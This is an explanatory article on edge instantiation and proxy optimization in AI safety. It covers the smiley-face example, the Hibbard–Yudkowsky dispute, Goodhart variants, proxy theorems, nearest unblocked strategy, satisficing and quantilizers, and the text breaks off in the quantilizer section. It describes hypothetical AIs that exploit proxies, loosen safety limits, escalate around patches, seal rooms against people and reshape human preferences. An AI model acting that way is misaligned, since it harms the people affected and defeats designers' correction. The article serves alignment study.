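# Edge instantiation: why optimizers select extreme, unintended solutions

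## What is edge instantiation, and where did the idea come from?

Edge instantiation is a proposed problem in the design of advanced artificial intelligence, in which an AI that searches hard for the best way to meet a goal tends to find a strange and extreme solution, even when the goal sounds harmless. The standard example is an AI with the goal of producing smiles. Its designers expect it to make people happy, since happy people smile. But if a picture of a smile counts as a smile, the AI can get the most smiles from a limited supply of matter by making each one as small as possible, so it turns all the matter within reach into molecular smiley faces.

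The AI's *objective*, or utility function, is the rule that scores each possible outcome, here by the number of smiles. An *optimizer* is any process that searches for options that score high on an objective, and a *maximizer* is an optimizer that takes the option with the highest expected score. The *solution space* is the set of all options the AI can consider, which here includes telling jokes, curing diseases, and building molecular faces. The number of smiles is a *proxy*, an objective that stands in for what the designers value but only partly matches it. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, describes a related hazard.

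The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of advanced AI. In *Edge instantiation*, a page on the wiki Arbital that he last edited on 12 March 2016, he hypothesized that most objectives we might try to write down or teach have their maximum at an edge of the solution space that is a "weird extreme" from our point of view. People have an ordinary outcome in mind and choose an objective that sounds as if it should score that outcome highly, but the highest-scoring solution is a very unnatural instance of what they asked for, or not an instance of it at all.

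Yudkowsky claims that maximizing leads an AI to extreme solutions, which is a stronger claim than that orders are ambiguous. An AI that picked at random among the many things the word "smile" covers might surprise us, but only by chance and in no particular direction. A maximizer compares everything that counts as a smile and chooses whatever gives the highest total, so it makes each face as small as physics allows. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general observation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values.

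Yudkowsky also called the problem "patch-resistant". He thought that it matters in practice for advanced AI, that it has no simple solution, and that most of the obvious fixes fail, but he did not mean that it was unsolvable. If designers forbid one bad option, the optimizer may switch to a similar one that is still allowed, called the nearest unblocked strategy. He considered *mild optimization*, which means pursuing a goal well enough and then stopping, an open research problem. He expected much less trouble from weak systems. An AI with few powers can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it will seem to work as intended until it gains other ways to produce them.

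### Perverse instantiation and unforeseen maxima

Edge instantiation is a special case of two broader ideas. The broader of the two is *perverse instantiation*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) for any case where an AI satisfies its stated goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who set it. In a 2014 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), John Danaher discussed Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal is to make us smile. The AI might paralyse everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin. If the programmers rule out direct interference with facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them.

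If every unintended method counts as perverse, though, the term covers much of what makes optimizers useful. Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, gives the example of the 37th move in the second game that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move. Its creators had not intended the move either, but people build such systems to find what they have not thought of themselves.

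An *unforeseen maximum* has to be bad by the designer's own standard, which removes this difficulty. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* sets out the idea with two scoring rules: $U$ is the objective that the programmer gives the AI, and $V$ is the programmer's own criterion of what is good. A policy $\pi$ is a course of action, and $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]$ is the score on $U$ to expect from following it. The programmer considers a set of policies $\Pi_N$, while the AI searches a set $\Pi_M$ that includes options the programmer never thought of. The trouble comes when three things hold at once:

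$$\pi_1 = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_N} \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]$$

$$\pi_0 = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_M} \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]$$

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_0] \ll \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_1]$$

$\pi_1$ scores highest on the objective among the policies the programmer considered, and $\pi_0$ scores highest among those the AI searches. But $\pi_0$ is far worse than $\pi_1$ by the programmer's own criterion.

Arbital's example is a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit by Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher at the institute IDSIA. He proposed that the best and most moral objective for an AI was the gain in compression of its sensory data over time. Compressing data means finding a shorter description of it, which is possible only if the data has a pattern. A scientist who discovers a law can replace a long table of observations with a short formula, so Schmidhuber expected his objective to lead an AI to science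 and art. In the questions afterwards, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI could instead build a device that encrypts long, regular streams of 1s and 0s with a random secret key and then reveals the key. Each stream looks like noise and will not compress until the key is revealed, when it shrinks to almost nothing. The AI could repeat this for an enormous gain on the objective each time, without anyone learning anything. Arbital attributes the oversight to people's tendency to search for options that are attractive to them, which keeps a policy that is both weird and worthless from coming to mind.

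An unforeseen maximum could in principle be a normal-looking option that the designer missed. Edge instantiation adds the prediction that it will usually be an extreme one, so designers can expect trouble without knowing what form it will take. Not every writer distinguishes the terms. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) classifies a solar system full of microscopic pictures of smiling humans simply as perverse instantiation.

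### The two premises

Yudkowsky's argument depends on the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. Without it, one could hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out what its makers meant and do that instead. Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, defended the thesis with David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". A mind that prefers a happy, varied civilization to a universe of paperclips has some step in its workings that ranks one above the other. Reversing that step, while leaving the mind's beliefs and planning ability alone, would produce an equally capable mind that prefers the paperclips. This argument supports the claim that such minds are possible, but it is little evidence of how often a given way of building AI would produce them.

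The argument also depends on the *complexity of value*, the claim that no short formula captures what people care about. If one did, designers could write it out in full, and even the most extreme way of maximizing it would be what we wanted. Arbital's page *complexity of value* cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value, which do not seem to reduce to one another, and argues that no one could encode the list in a page of code. Nobody can prove this without first settling what makes things valuable at all, but the length of the list makes it intuitive. Arbital compares searching for a simple objective with a good maximum to searching for a thousand-byte program that approximately reproduces the text of *Hamlet*.

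People can teach an objective by example instead of writing it down, and the learned objective can be as complicated as the examples require. The dispute that produced the smiley face example was about whether the maximum of such an objective lies where the teachers expect.

### The dispute with Hibbard

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001), a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, asked how to make machines safe if they are far more intelligent than humans. He rejected fixed laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and he did not like the thought of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted machines to have emotions instead, above all love for humans. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would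 then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex machines, as the signal that rewards or punishes their behaviour.

Arbital's retelling reduces Hibbard's proposal to a goal of making humans smile, which makes it sound cruder than it was. Hibbard even warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average human happiness, since that might reward behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. He had identified an unforeseen maximum, though not the one Yudkowsky later raised with him.

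An early version of the smiley face example appeared on the SL4 mailing list in May 2003. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, suggested a law requiring any sufficiently powerful learning machine to have human happiness as its only initial source of reward, with behaviour experts training the part that recognizes happiness. Yudkowsky answered that quintillions of "tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a rule, and that the AI would appear to work until it had the power to replace humans with them. Hibbard replied that this described a stimulus-response loop and had nothing to do with intelligence. An intelligent mind, he argued, builds a model of the world in which happiness goes with family life, food, freedom and a meaningful vocation. He wrote that his own values rested on something as simple as the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but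 that it never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks. He used the 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure and asked whether the galaxy would end up covered in molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, objected that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer of human expressions more accurate than any person, and that tiny pictures would not fool it. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, then argued that Yudkowsky's scenario was contradictory because it needs an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

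The objection is strong. Telling a face from a drawing is far easier than rebuilding a galaxy, so a story in which a machine can rebuild the galaxy but can't recognize the face looks contrived. Hibbard also had a fair complaint about the choice of target, because by 7 June 2006 he had repudiated hard-wired values learned by supervised training (from examples that humans have labelled), although he was not sure that they had to fail. In a 2004 design he had proposed two sets of learning processes. One would keep learning what human happiness is, with people's agreement as its reward. The other would learn how to behave, and its reward would be human happiness as defined by the first.

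Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the old proposal and the new one. On 6 June he wrote, "The AI *is* the code," meaning that there is no sensible mind separate from the program to overrule it when its verdicts look silly. While the AI is weak, it cannot make molecular smileys, so no trainer labels one "not a smile". Once it can make them, it is too late to correct it.

Yudkowsky replied more fully six days later. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell smileys from smiles, since comparing the pixels is enough for that. But the outcome depends on which of the two the objective rewards, and the images don't determine that. Suppose the training set marks three smiles as positive and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars as negative. The AI later encounters new smiles, along with galaxies and molecular smileys. One rule counts only the human smiles as positive, and another counts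 the smileys too. Both rules fit every training label, and more computing power doesn't help the AI choose between them.

Hibbard's best answer came on 15 June. Hibbard argued that people also face countless possible ways of classifying things, yet agree well enough to know what others mean. An AI rewarded for agreeing with humans on classifications will therefore learn the human consensus, which is clear that a molecular smiley is not a human. This is a good answer about classification, but the AI still needs some signal that people agree, and that signal is another proxy. Yudkowsky had already described an extreme way to satisfy it, with molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

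Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, illustrated the gap between examples and concepts by counting the possible ways to classify images. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible images and $2^{2^{65{,}536}}$ ways of sorting them into smiles and everything else. Any realistic training set is consistent with a vast number of these classifications, and which one the learner adopts depends on its inductive bias, its built-in preference for some generalizations over others. A learner with a suitable bias can still generalize well to cases like those it has seen, so the count alone doesn't show that learning will fail. The danger lies in cases far outside the training set, where a powerful optimizer would search for solutions.

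The smiley-face story combines two failures. An AI might learn the wrong concept of "smile", or it might learn the right one and still maximize smiles in a terrible way. Hibbard's objection applies only to the first failure. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky grants him an AI with a perfect concept of a human smile, and the superintelligent AI still wires people's faces into permanent smiles and starts copying them. This is the purer case of edge instantiation because the AI isn't confused about what a smile is. Bostrom made the same point in a passage quoted in Danaher's IEET commentary: "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." Its final goal would still be to make us happy, and it would care about what the programmers meant only as a means to that goal.

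Hibbard later found a failure of this kind in his own proposal. Hibbard (2012) admitted in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* that the AI would maximize its reward by modifying humans to be easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face claim, which he now called moot. Hibbard (2014) argued in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that machines should learn human values statistically and judge outcomes at one time from the standpoint of humans at another. Under that scheme, making people easier to please would not necessarily raise the score.

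Hibbard never gave up the view that capable machines can learn human values. In the 2012 *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he held that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn them. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, replied that "capability does not imply motivation". Richard Loosemore later raised an objection similar to Hibbard's in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, adding that designers could simply make an AI check its plans with its programmers before acting.

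Language models have revived the objection. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these models understand morality too well to be prone to exploiting badly specified goals. He asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it rejected infecting all humans with tumours to speed up the research. This answer seems to support Hibbard's prediction that machines would learn what people mean. But Yudkowsky's reply was about what an objective rewards, and a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about that.

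## Why would the highest-scoring solution be an extreme one?

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on Edge.org, wrote that if a system optimizes over $n$ variables but its objective depends on only $k$ of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Yudkowsky credits this observation to him. If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. Russell compared it to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

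He offered this as an observation, without a proof, and said only that it "often" happens. An optimizer has no reason to change a variable that isn't in its objective unless the change improves something that is. It usually does, because most things people care about compete for the same money, time or matter.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI divides 100 units of a resource between two uses, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and people value the outcome at

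$$V = \sqrt{s_1} + \sqrt{s_2}$$

The square roots give diminishing returns, so the first units put into either use add more value than later ones. The AI starts at (10, 90), where true value is 12.65. Its objective counts only $s_1$, so it moves units from $s_2$ to $s_1$. At first this is what people want, and true value climbs to its maximum of 14.14 at (50, 50). But the AI's score keeps rising with every unit it moves, so it continues. At (90, 10) true value is back at 12.65, and each further unit moved removes at least three times as much true value as it adds. The AI stops at (100, 0), where true value is 10, because no units are left to move.

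The obvious repair is to mention both variables. Suppose the designers do so but slightly underrate $s_2$, giving it a weight of 0.9 instead of 1. The result then depends on whether they also kept the square roots:

| Proxy | Split with the highest score | True value there |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | (100, 0) | 10 |
| $s_1 + 0.9\,s_2$ | (100, 0) | 10 |
| $\sqrt{s_1} + 0.9\sqrt{s_2}$ | about (55, 45) | 14.12 |

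Under the linear proxy, each unit the AI moves from $s_2$ to $s_1$ adds 0.1 to the score, however many it has already moved, so the score is highest when it has moved them all. With the square roots, the same mistake in the weight reduces true value by only about 0.02.

Whether an optimizer goes to an extreme depends on both the shape of its objective and what the objective leaves out. Diminishing returns protect only the variables that the objective includes, so a proxy of $\sqrt{s_1}$ alone would still be maximized at (100, 0). An extreme is not always bad, since (100, 0) would be the best split if people cared only about $s_1$.

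### When the objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of the first case. In its model, the world has $L$ attributes, and people always prefer more of each. The AI's objective also rises with each attribute it counts, but it counts only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. A cost function that increases with every attribute limits which states are possible, and each attribute has a minimum value. The paper proves that if the AI settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state.

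To prove this, suppose that the highest-scoring state left an omitted attribute above its floor. The AI could lower that attribute slightly without affecting the score, then use the freed resources to raise an attribute that does count. That would increase the score, so the state was not the highest-scoring one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so true value is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. But well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. If the proxy is the sum of those two and no attribute can go below zero, the AI ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the others, for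 a true value of about 14.14. In the simulation, true value first rises and then falls as the AI optimizes the proxy, and the same happens for every pair of attributes the designers might have chosen.

They also identify a condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level of true value, the set of states that are at least that good and that the cost function allows, ignoring the floors, must be closed and bounded. Changing the world far enough in any direction then makes it either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Under this condition, optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute eventually drives true value below any given level, provided the omitted attribute has a low enough floor. If attributes contribute separately to value and cost, and the cost of increasing an attribute never approaches zero, then diminishing returns are enough to meet the condition, meaning that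 the value gained per unit of cost shrinks toward zero as an attribute grows.

The proviso about floors matters. In the allocation example, $s_2$ can't go below zero, so true value never falls below 10. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) gives a case in which a floor can make the proxy beneficial. Two goods $x$ and $y$ are worth $x + y$, the limit on them is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and the AI maximizes $x$ alone. It ends near (4.25, 0), which is worse than starting at (3, 3) but slightly better than starting at (2, 2). Neth also finds the condition too strict, since it excludes any measure of value with a limit to how bad things can get. A proxy can do harm even if there is a worst possible outcome.

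He proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor would be worse than today. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem then guarantees that an AI that reaches the proxy's maximum leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing. The split (10, 90) meets this condition. A wasteful starting point of (4, 36), with 60 units idle, does not, because it is worth only 8 and even the extreme split is an improvement. This seems the more useful test, because it depends on the current state of the world and not on how far things could fall in principle. It still concerns only the end of the process and does not show how soon the harm begins.

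### When the objective leaves nothing out

Neth's other complaint is that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only "subset proxies", which omit attributes. A proxy can also include every attribute but weigh them wrongly, like the linear one above. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Their "tradeoff proxies" increase with every attribute that people care about but may exchange one for another at different rates than people would.

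Such a proxy can guarantee only that the AI ends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where raising one attribute means lowering another. Cross and colleagues prove that when the possible states are bounded, every point on the frontier maximizes some tradeoff proxy, including the point people like least. In their example, an AI runs a restaurant using a proxy that rewards both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Under some proxies of this kind, the highest-scoring plan is to serve as many meals as possible and let satisfaction drop to nothing. How bad the result can be depends on the frontier. In the allocation example, every split of the full 100 units lies on the frontier and the worst split is worth 10, so maximizing a tradeoff proxy can't produce an outcome worth less than 10.

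They also ask whether testing an AI's values before deployment would catch a dangerous proxy. In their railway example, an AI controls two switches at a junction that two trains are approaching. Either train can go straight or turn, and if both turn, they crash.

| State | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
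| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI agrees with people about three states out of four, but an optimizer with these values will still choose the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that in any finite world where people rate no state as perfect, a test that tolerates disagreement about even one state will admit some proxy that scores the worst state highest. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 states, so an AI could agree with people on about 99.9999% of them and still choose the worst one.

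In a continuous world, however closely a scoring function matches people's true values on average, it can still give its highest score to the worst state. For example, it could equal their true values everywhere except near the worst state, where a spike raises the score above all others. If the spike is thin enough, the function can pass any test that samples states at random and allows some small rate of error.

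These results show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that they are likely. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and call their spiked function "not particularly natural". Estimating the likelihood would require knowing which proxies training tends to produce, which their model doesn't include. A railway engineer would also check the crash first instead of sampling states at random, although nobody can do this for disasters they haven't thought of. The linear proxy is more worrying than the spiked function in one respect, because a designer might easily write it.

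### How much would a designer have to specify?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the stronger claim that nearly any objective people actually give a sufficiently capable AI would lead to catastrophe, because a safe objective would need an impractical amount of information. In the paper's model, a designer fixes in advance a proxy that scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The AI then learns how its environment works and maximizes the proxy.

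They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. An untrained robot that knows nothing will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary objective will rearrange the world to suit it, which is much worse. Catastrophe means an average result below some threshold between the two. To stay above the threshold, the designer needs at least this much information:

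$$I \ge \frac{1}{p} \times D$$

$I$ is the number of bits of information the proxy carries about what the designer really wants. $D$ grows with the number of bits it takes to identify one safe outcome. Each outcome has an average chance that a capable AI could bring it about if it tried, and $p$ is the highest of these chances. Because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, the proxy has to contain a contingency plan that lists roughly $1/p$ safe outcomes.

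Marklund and colleagues apply this to an AI that maintains the software of an energy grid. Suppose its objective penalizes outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the AI loosens the limits and risks a huge blackout. The designers could patch this failure once they saw it, but there are too many other possible failures to list. An outcome is an entire future record of requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to describe. Any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, so the plan might need millions or billions of records.

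The bound assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences are not independent in this way, since anyone who knows that a blackout in a million homes is bad can infer that a blackout in a million and one homes is bad too. If such inferences were impossible, the designer would have to list safe outcomes one by one. Much of the conclusion therefore follows from assuming independence.

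Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, but different groups are still independent. Here $p$ is the chance that at least one member of a group is attainable, which could be much higher than the chance for a single outcome. They argue that it need not be, but their argument assumes that the members of a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If a group instead has a million members, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the chance that at least one is attainable is about 63%, and the multiplier $1/p$ drops from a million to about 1.6. Real preferences probably fall somewhere between these cases, so the theorem does not yet establish that a safe objective is out of reach. It also concerns an AI that optimizes without restraint,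 and Marklund and colleagues show that a suitably limited one can do some good even with a crude proxy.

### How does this differ from Goodhart's law?

Edge instantiation is about where the maximum of an objective lies, unlike Goodhart's law, which is about whether a measure remains informative. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's original warning that statistical patterns tend to break down when someone tries to use them for control.

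Extreme solutions and misleading measurements can each occur without the other. Nobody in the allocation example measures or estimates anything, yet the AI still chooses an extreme allocation. An employer who hires the applicant with the best test score will tend to get someone who was lucky on the day. The new employee may disappoint, but is still an ordinary applicant.

Decision theorists call the employer's problem the *optimizer's curse*. Even if every estimate is right on average, the option with the highest estimate is likely to be overestimated. In an example from Yudkowsky, five options are worth $10 each, and estimates of their value have a typical error of $2. Another five would each lose $20, but the typical error is $100. If the errors follow a bell curve, one of the bad options will look best about nine times out of ten. The more options an optimizer considers, the more it is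 likely to overestimate the one it chooses.

Yudkowsky calls the combination of this effect and Goodhart's law *Goodhart's curse*. An AI that maximizes a proxy $U$ instead of the true value $V$ tends to find places where $U$ is higher than $V$. This doesn't require malice, because those are likely places to find a high $U$.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law, two of which matter here. In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise. In the *extremal* variant, the relationship between proxy and goal at extreme values differs from the one people observed. The assumed relationship may have been too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or the underlying conditions may change, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can measure.

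Edge instantiation resembles the extremal variant of Goodhart's law much more than the regressional one. Someone who watched the AI move from (10, 90) to (50, 50) would conclude that $s_1$ was an excellent measure of true value, since the two rose together at every step. Only beyond (50, 50) does true value fall as $s_1$ rises.

Noise alone does not produce this reversal, and Yudkowsky gives a counterexample to the idea that strong optimization of a proxy always backfires. Suppose the proxy $U$ and the true value $V$ are positively correlated and follow a joint normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of a bell curve, and only $U$ can be observed. If $U$ is $V$ plus independent noise, and $V$ and the noise have equal variance and average zero, then an option that scores 6 has an expected true value of 3, and one that scores 10 has an expected true value of 5. The highest-scoring option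 is expected to be worth less than its score, but choosing it is still the best policy. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove a broader version, in which the goal and the error may be correlated as long as the goal varies more. As the AI raises the minimum score it accepts, the expected value of the goal rises without limit, but the correlation between score and goal among the accepted options shrinks to zero. They call this case "benign" because the score is no longer a good measure when judged by correlation, but no harm follows.

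This result depends partly on errors rarely being enormous, which is true of the normal distribution but may not be true in the real world. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which very large errors are much more common than very large values of the goal, and tend to occur where the goal's value is low. In that case, the expected value of the goal falls toward zero, its minimum, as the AI selects for higher scores.

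The other is that a normal distribution has no boundary. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, which lists edge instantiation as a related concept, takes the same correlated quantities but allows only points inside a large circle around the origin. As the AI samples more points, it at first finds ones that are better on both measures. With enough samples, though, it picks a point near the edge of the circle, where $U$ is as high as possible and $V$ is close to zero. The correlation then no longer matters, and the limits of what is possible determine the choice, as in the allocation example.

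Researchers have not settled how often real objectives behave like the benign case. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that harmful failure is plausibly the default for heavily optimized general-purpose AI, because the favourable cases need narrow conditions. They also argue that nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will become harmful. Their argument depends on what the errors in real objectives look like, which mathematics alone can't settle. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common the dangerous distributions are in practice.

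## Why do simple fixes fail, and what might work?

Yudkowsky tests several fixes on a version of the sorcerer's apprentice story. Someone tells an AI to fill a cauldron, expecting it to use about four buckets of water, and the AI floods the workplace. In the simplest case, the AI's score rises with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four. That mistake is easy to see and correct, but the obvious corrections all still allow an extreme solution.

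### Forbidding the bad option

Suppose the designers forbid the AI from moving more than 50 kilograms of material. It can stay under the limit by building a small machine that builds more machines, which then flood the room. Flooding still scores highest, so the AI finds the nearest unblocked strategy, a route to flooding that the rule doesn't cover.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives a longer example, in which an AI has the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. When it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin, the programmers add a penalty of 100 points for that. The AI switches to giving them cocaine, and after the programmers penalize every prohibited drug, it starts planning research into a new one. When they ban drugging people by force, it designs a separate machine to do it, then pays humans to do it, then plans an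 advertising campaign for heroin. After one more patch, it goes back to taking out the rubbish. Later, when it is too capable for anyone to edit against its will, it notices that it could alter people's brains directly.

In a naval wargame in the early 1980s, a rule change created more loopholes than it removed. The original rules required each fleet to hold back some ships as fuel tenders. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko used warships as tenders, so that they could trade places with damaged ships at the front. After the organizers changed the rules, one new loophole let a fleet benefit from sinking its own damaged ships, because they reduced its agility.

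The argument applies only under three conditions. First, the AI must be searching for whatever meets some criterion, so that what made the banned option attractive also makes similar options attractive. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to check all of those options. In tic-tac-toe, a ban on the centre square works because a designer can confirm that no other square does the same job. Third, the AI must lack an exact definition of what people value in that domain. Chess is too complicated to check move by move, but a chess program doesn't need endless patches because the rules define a win exactly.

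Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, accepted most of this but doubted that it would matter. In the comments on the Arbital page, he wrote that nobody was likely to build a system that maximizes one thing and excludes bad solutions with improvised penalties, because that "looks totally doomed". He thought sensible researchers would avoid building AI around an explicit objective at all. Yudkowsky suggested that they disagreed about whether advanced AI would maximize anything over a rich space of options. He expected Christiano to say no and to point to "approval agents", which choose the actions that a human overseer would rate most highly. Yudkowsky bet that a more detailed design for these agents would turn out to maximize something too.

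Later practice partly supports both of them. Language model developers rarely write out the whole objective by hand, and often train a separate reward model on human judgements. But they then train the language model to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for changing too much.

### Asking for less

The designers of the cauldron AI could instead stop rewarding extra water by setting the objective to 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. No outcome can then score above 1, but the AI can never be quite certain of success. If filling the cauldron once gives a 99.9% chance, the AI might reach 99.99% by building more agents that keep refilling it in case something removes the water. This would raise the expected score from 0.999 to 0.9999, so a maximizer would build the extra agents.

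A small penalty could outweigh this gain. If the objective deducted 0.001 points for each extra agent, the AI would build none. But the designers would also have to set a penalty for everything else the AI might use or damage, and the AI would lose no points for anything they forgot.

Asking for an exact amount creates a similar incentive. Let $v$ be the number of litres in the cauldron and let the score be $-(v-40)^2$, which is highest at 40 litres. If the AI follows a plan $\pi$, its expected score is

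$$\mathbb{E}[-(v-40)^2 \mid \pi] = -\mathrm{Var}(v \mid \pi) - (\mathbb{E}[v \mid \pi] - 40)^2$$

The second term on the right is the penalty for missing the target on average, which the AI can eliminate by doing its job. The first is the variance, which measures how widely the amount varies around its average. If spills and evaporation make the level vary by a typical 1 litre, the expected score is −1. Reducing the variation to 0.1 litres raises the score to −0.01, and the AI can gain by removing any variation that remains. It therefore has a reason to seal the room, take control of the water supply and keep people out. These actions push the variance to an extreme, even though the target for $v$ is ordinary.

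A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough. Suppose the threshold is an expected score of 0.999 on the 0-or-1 goal. Four buckets pass, but so does flooding the room, and the rule doesn't favour either, so the choice depends on the rest of the AI. Yudkowsky imagines that the part that suggests plans is optimizing to save disk space and happens to suggest the flood. He thinks the problem is hard to patch because an AI's reasoning has many stages, any of which might rank the options and take the top one.

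A satisficer might also build a maximizer or turn itself into one, since a maximizer would easily pass the threshold. Arbital's *Other-izing* describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, meaning that a satisficer can approve of staying as it is but also of becoming something else. A satisficer can also be wasteful. If the threshold is 0.95 and the AI has a plan worth 0.98, it would be just as willing to follow that plan only 97% of the time and do something worthless the other 3%. The page leaves open the problem of finding a better rule that an agent with limited computing power could use and would keep.

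### Full coverage and low impact

Yudkowsky concluded that, unless someone finds another way out, a powerful AI needs low impact, mild optimization or full coverage of human values, meaning that its objective includes everything people care about. An AI with full coverage won't sacrifice human freedom to make people safer, because freedom is also part of its objective.

This would remove the problem at its source, but it would be difficult because designers would have to get the weights roughly right as well as the list. A linear proxy with slightly wrong weights can still have its maximum at an extreme. Marklund and colleagues, whose information bound applies to objectives fixed in advance, propose that an AI could instead keep learning what people want from corrections, its own questions and its surroundings.

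An AI that learns this way might still change people to make them easier to satisfy, the flaw Hibbard found in his own proposal. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug.

A low-impact AI tries to complete its task without changing much else. Four buckets of water would incur a small penalty and a flood a large one. In 2016 Yudkowsky knew of no formula that captured this idea, but researchers have since proposed several. They typically penalize departures from a baseline, which is often what would happen if the AI did nothing, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two prominent measures:

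- *Relative reachability* penalizes actions that make it harder for the AI to reach other states of the world. Smashing a vase therefore costs more than moving it.
- *Attainable utility preservation* penalizes actions that greatly change how well the AI could pursue a range of other goals. The idea is that an action with large effects on many goals probably has a large effect on what people care about.

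The same paper extends the second measure by adjusting the strength of the penalty as the AI operates, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. But *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) objects that existing measures work only in fairly simple environments, such as small simulated grids. These measures require the AI to observe the state of the world, which it can't fully do in an open-ended environment.

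Limiting an AI's impact doesn't prevent every case of edge instantiation, because a solution can be a perverse reading of the request without having large effects. A maximizer would also try to drive its measured impact as close to zero as possible, and could exploit any flaw in the measure to do so. Mild optimization would make it less likely to find and exploit such flaws, so the two approaches complement each other.

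### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as an attempt to make mild optimization precise, in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. The designers choose a trusted distribution over actions, for example by weighting each action by how likely a person is to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score, discards all but the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks at random from the rest, keeping their original relative weights.

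This makes each remaining action $1/q$ times as likely as before. If the trusted distribution has a chance $p$ of picking a disastrous action, then

$$\Pr(\text{disaster}) \le \frac{p}{q}$$

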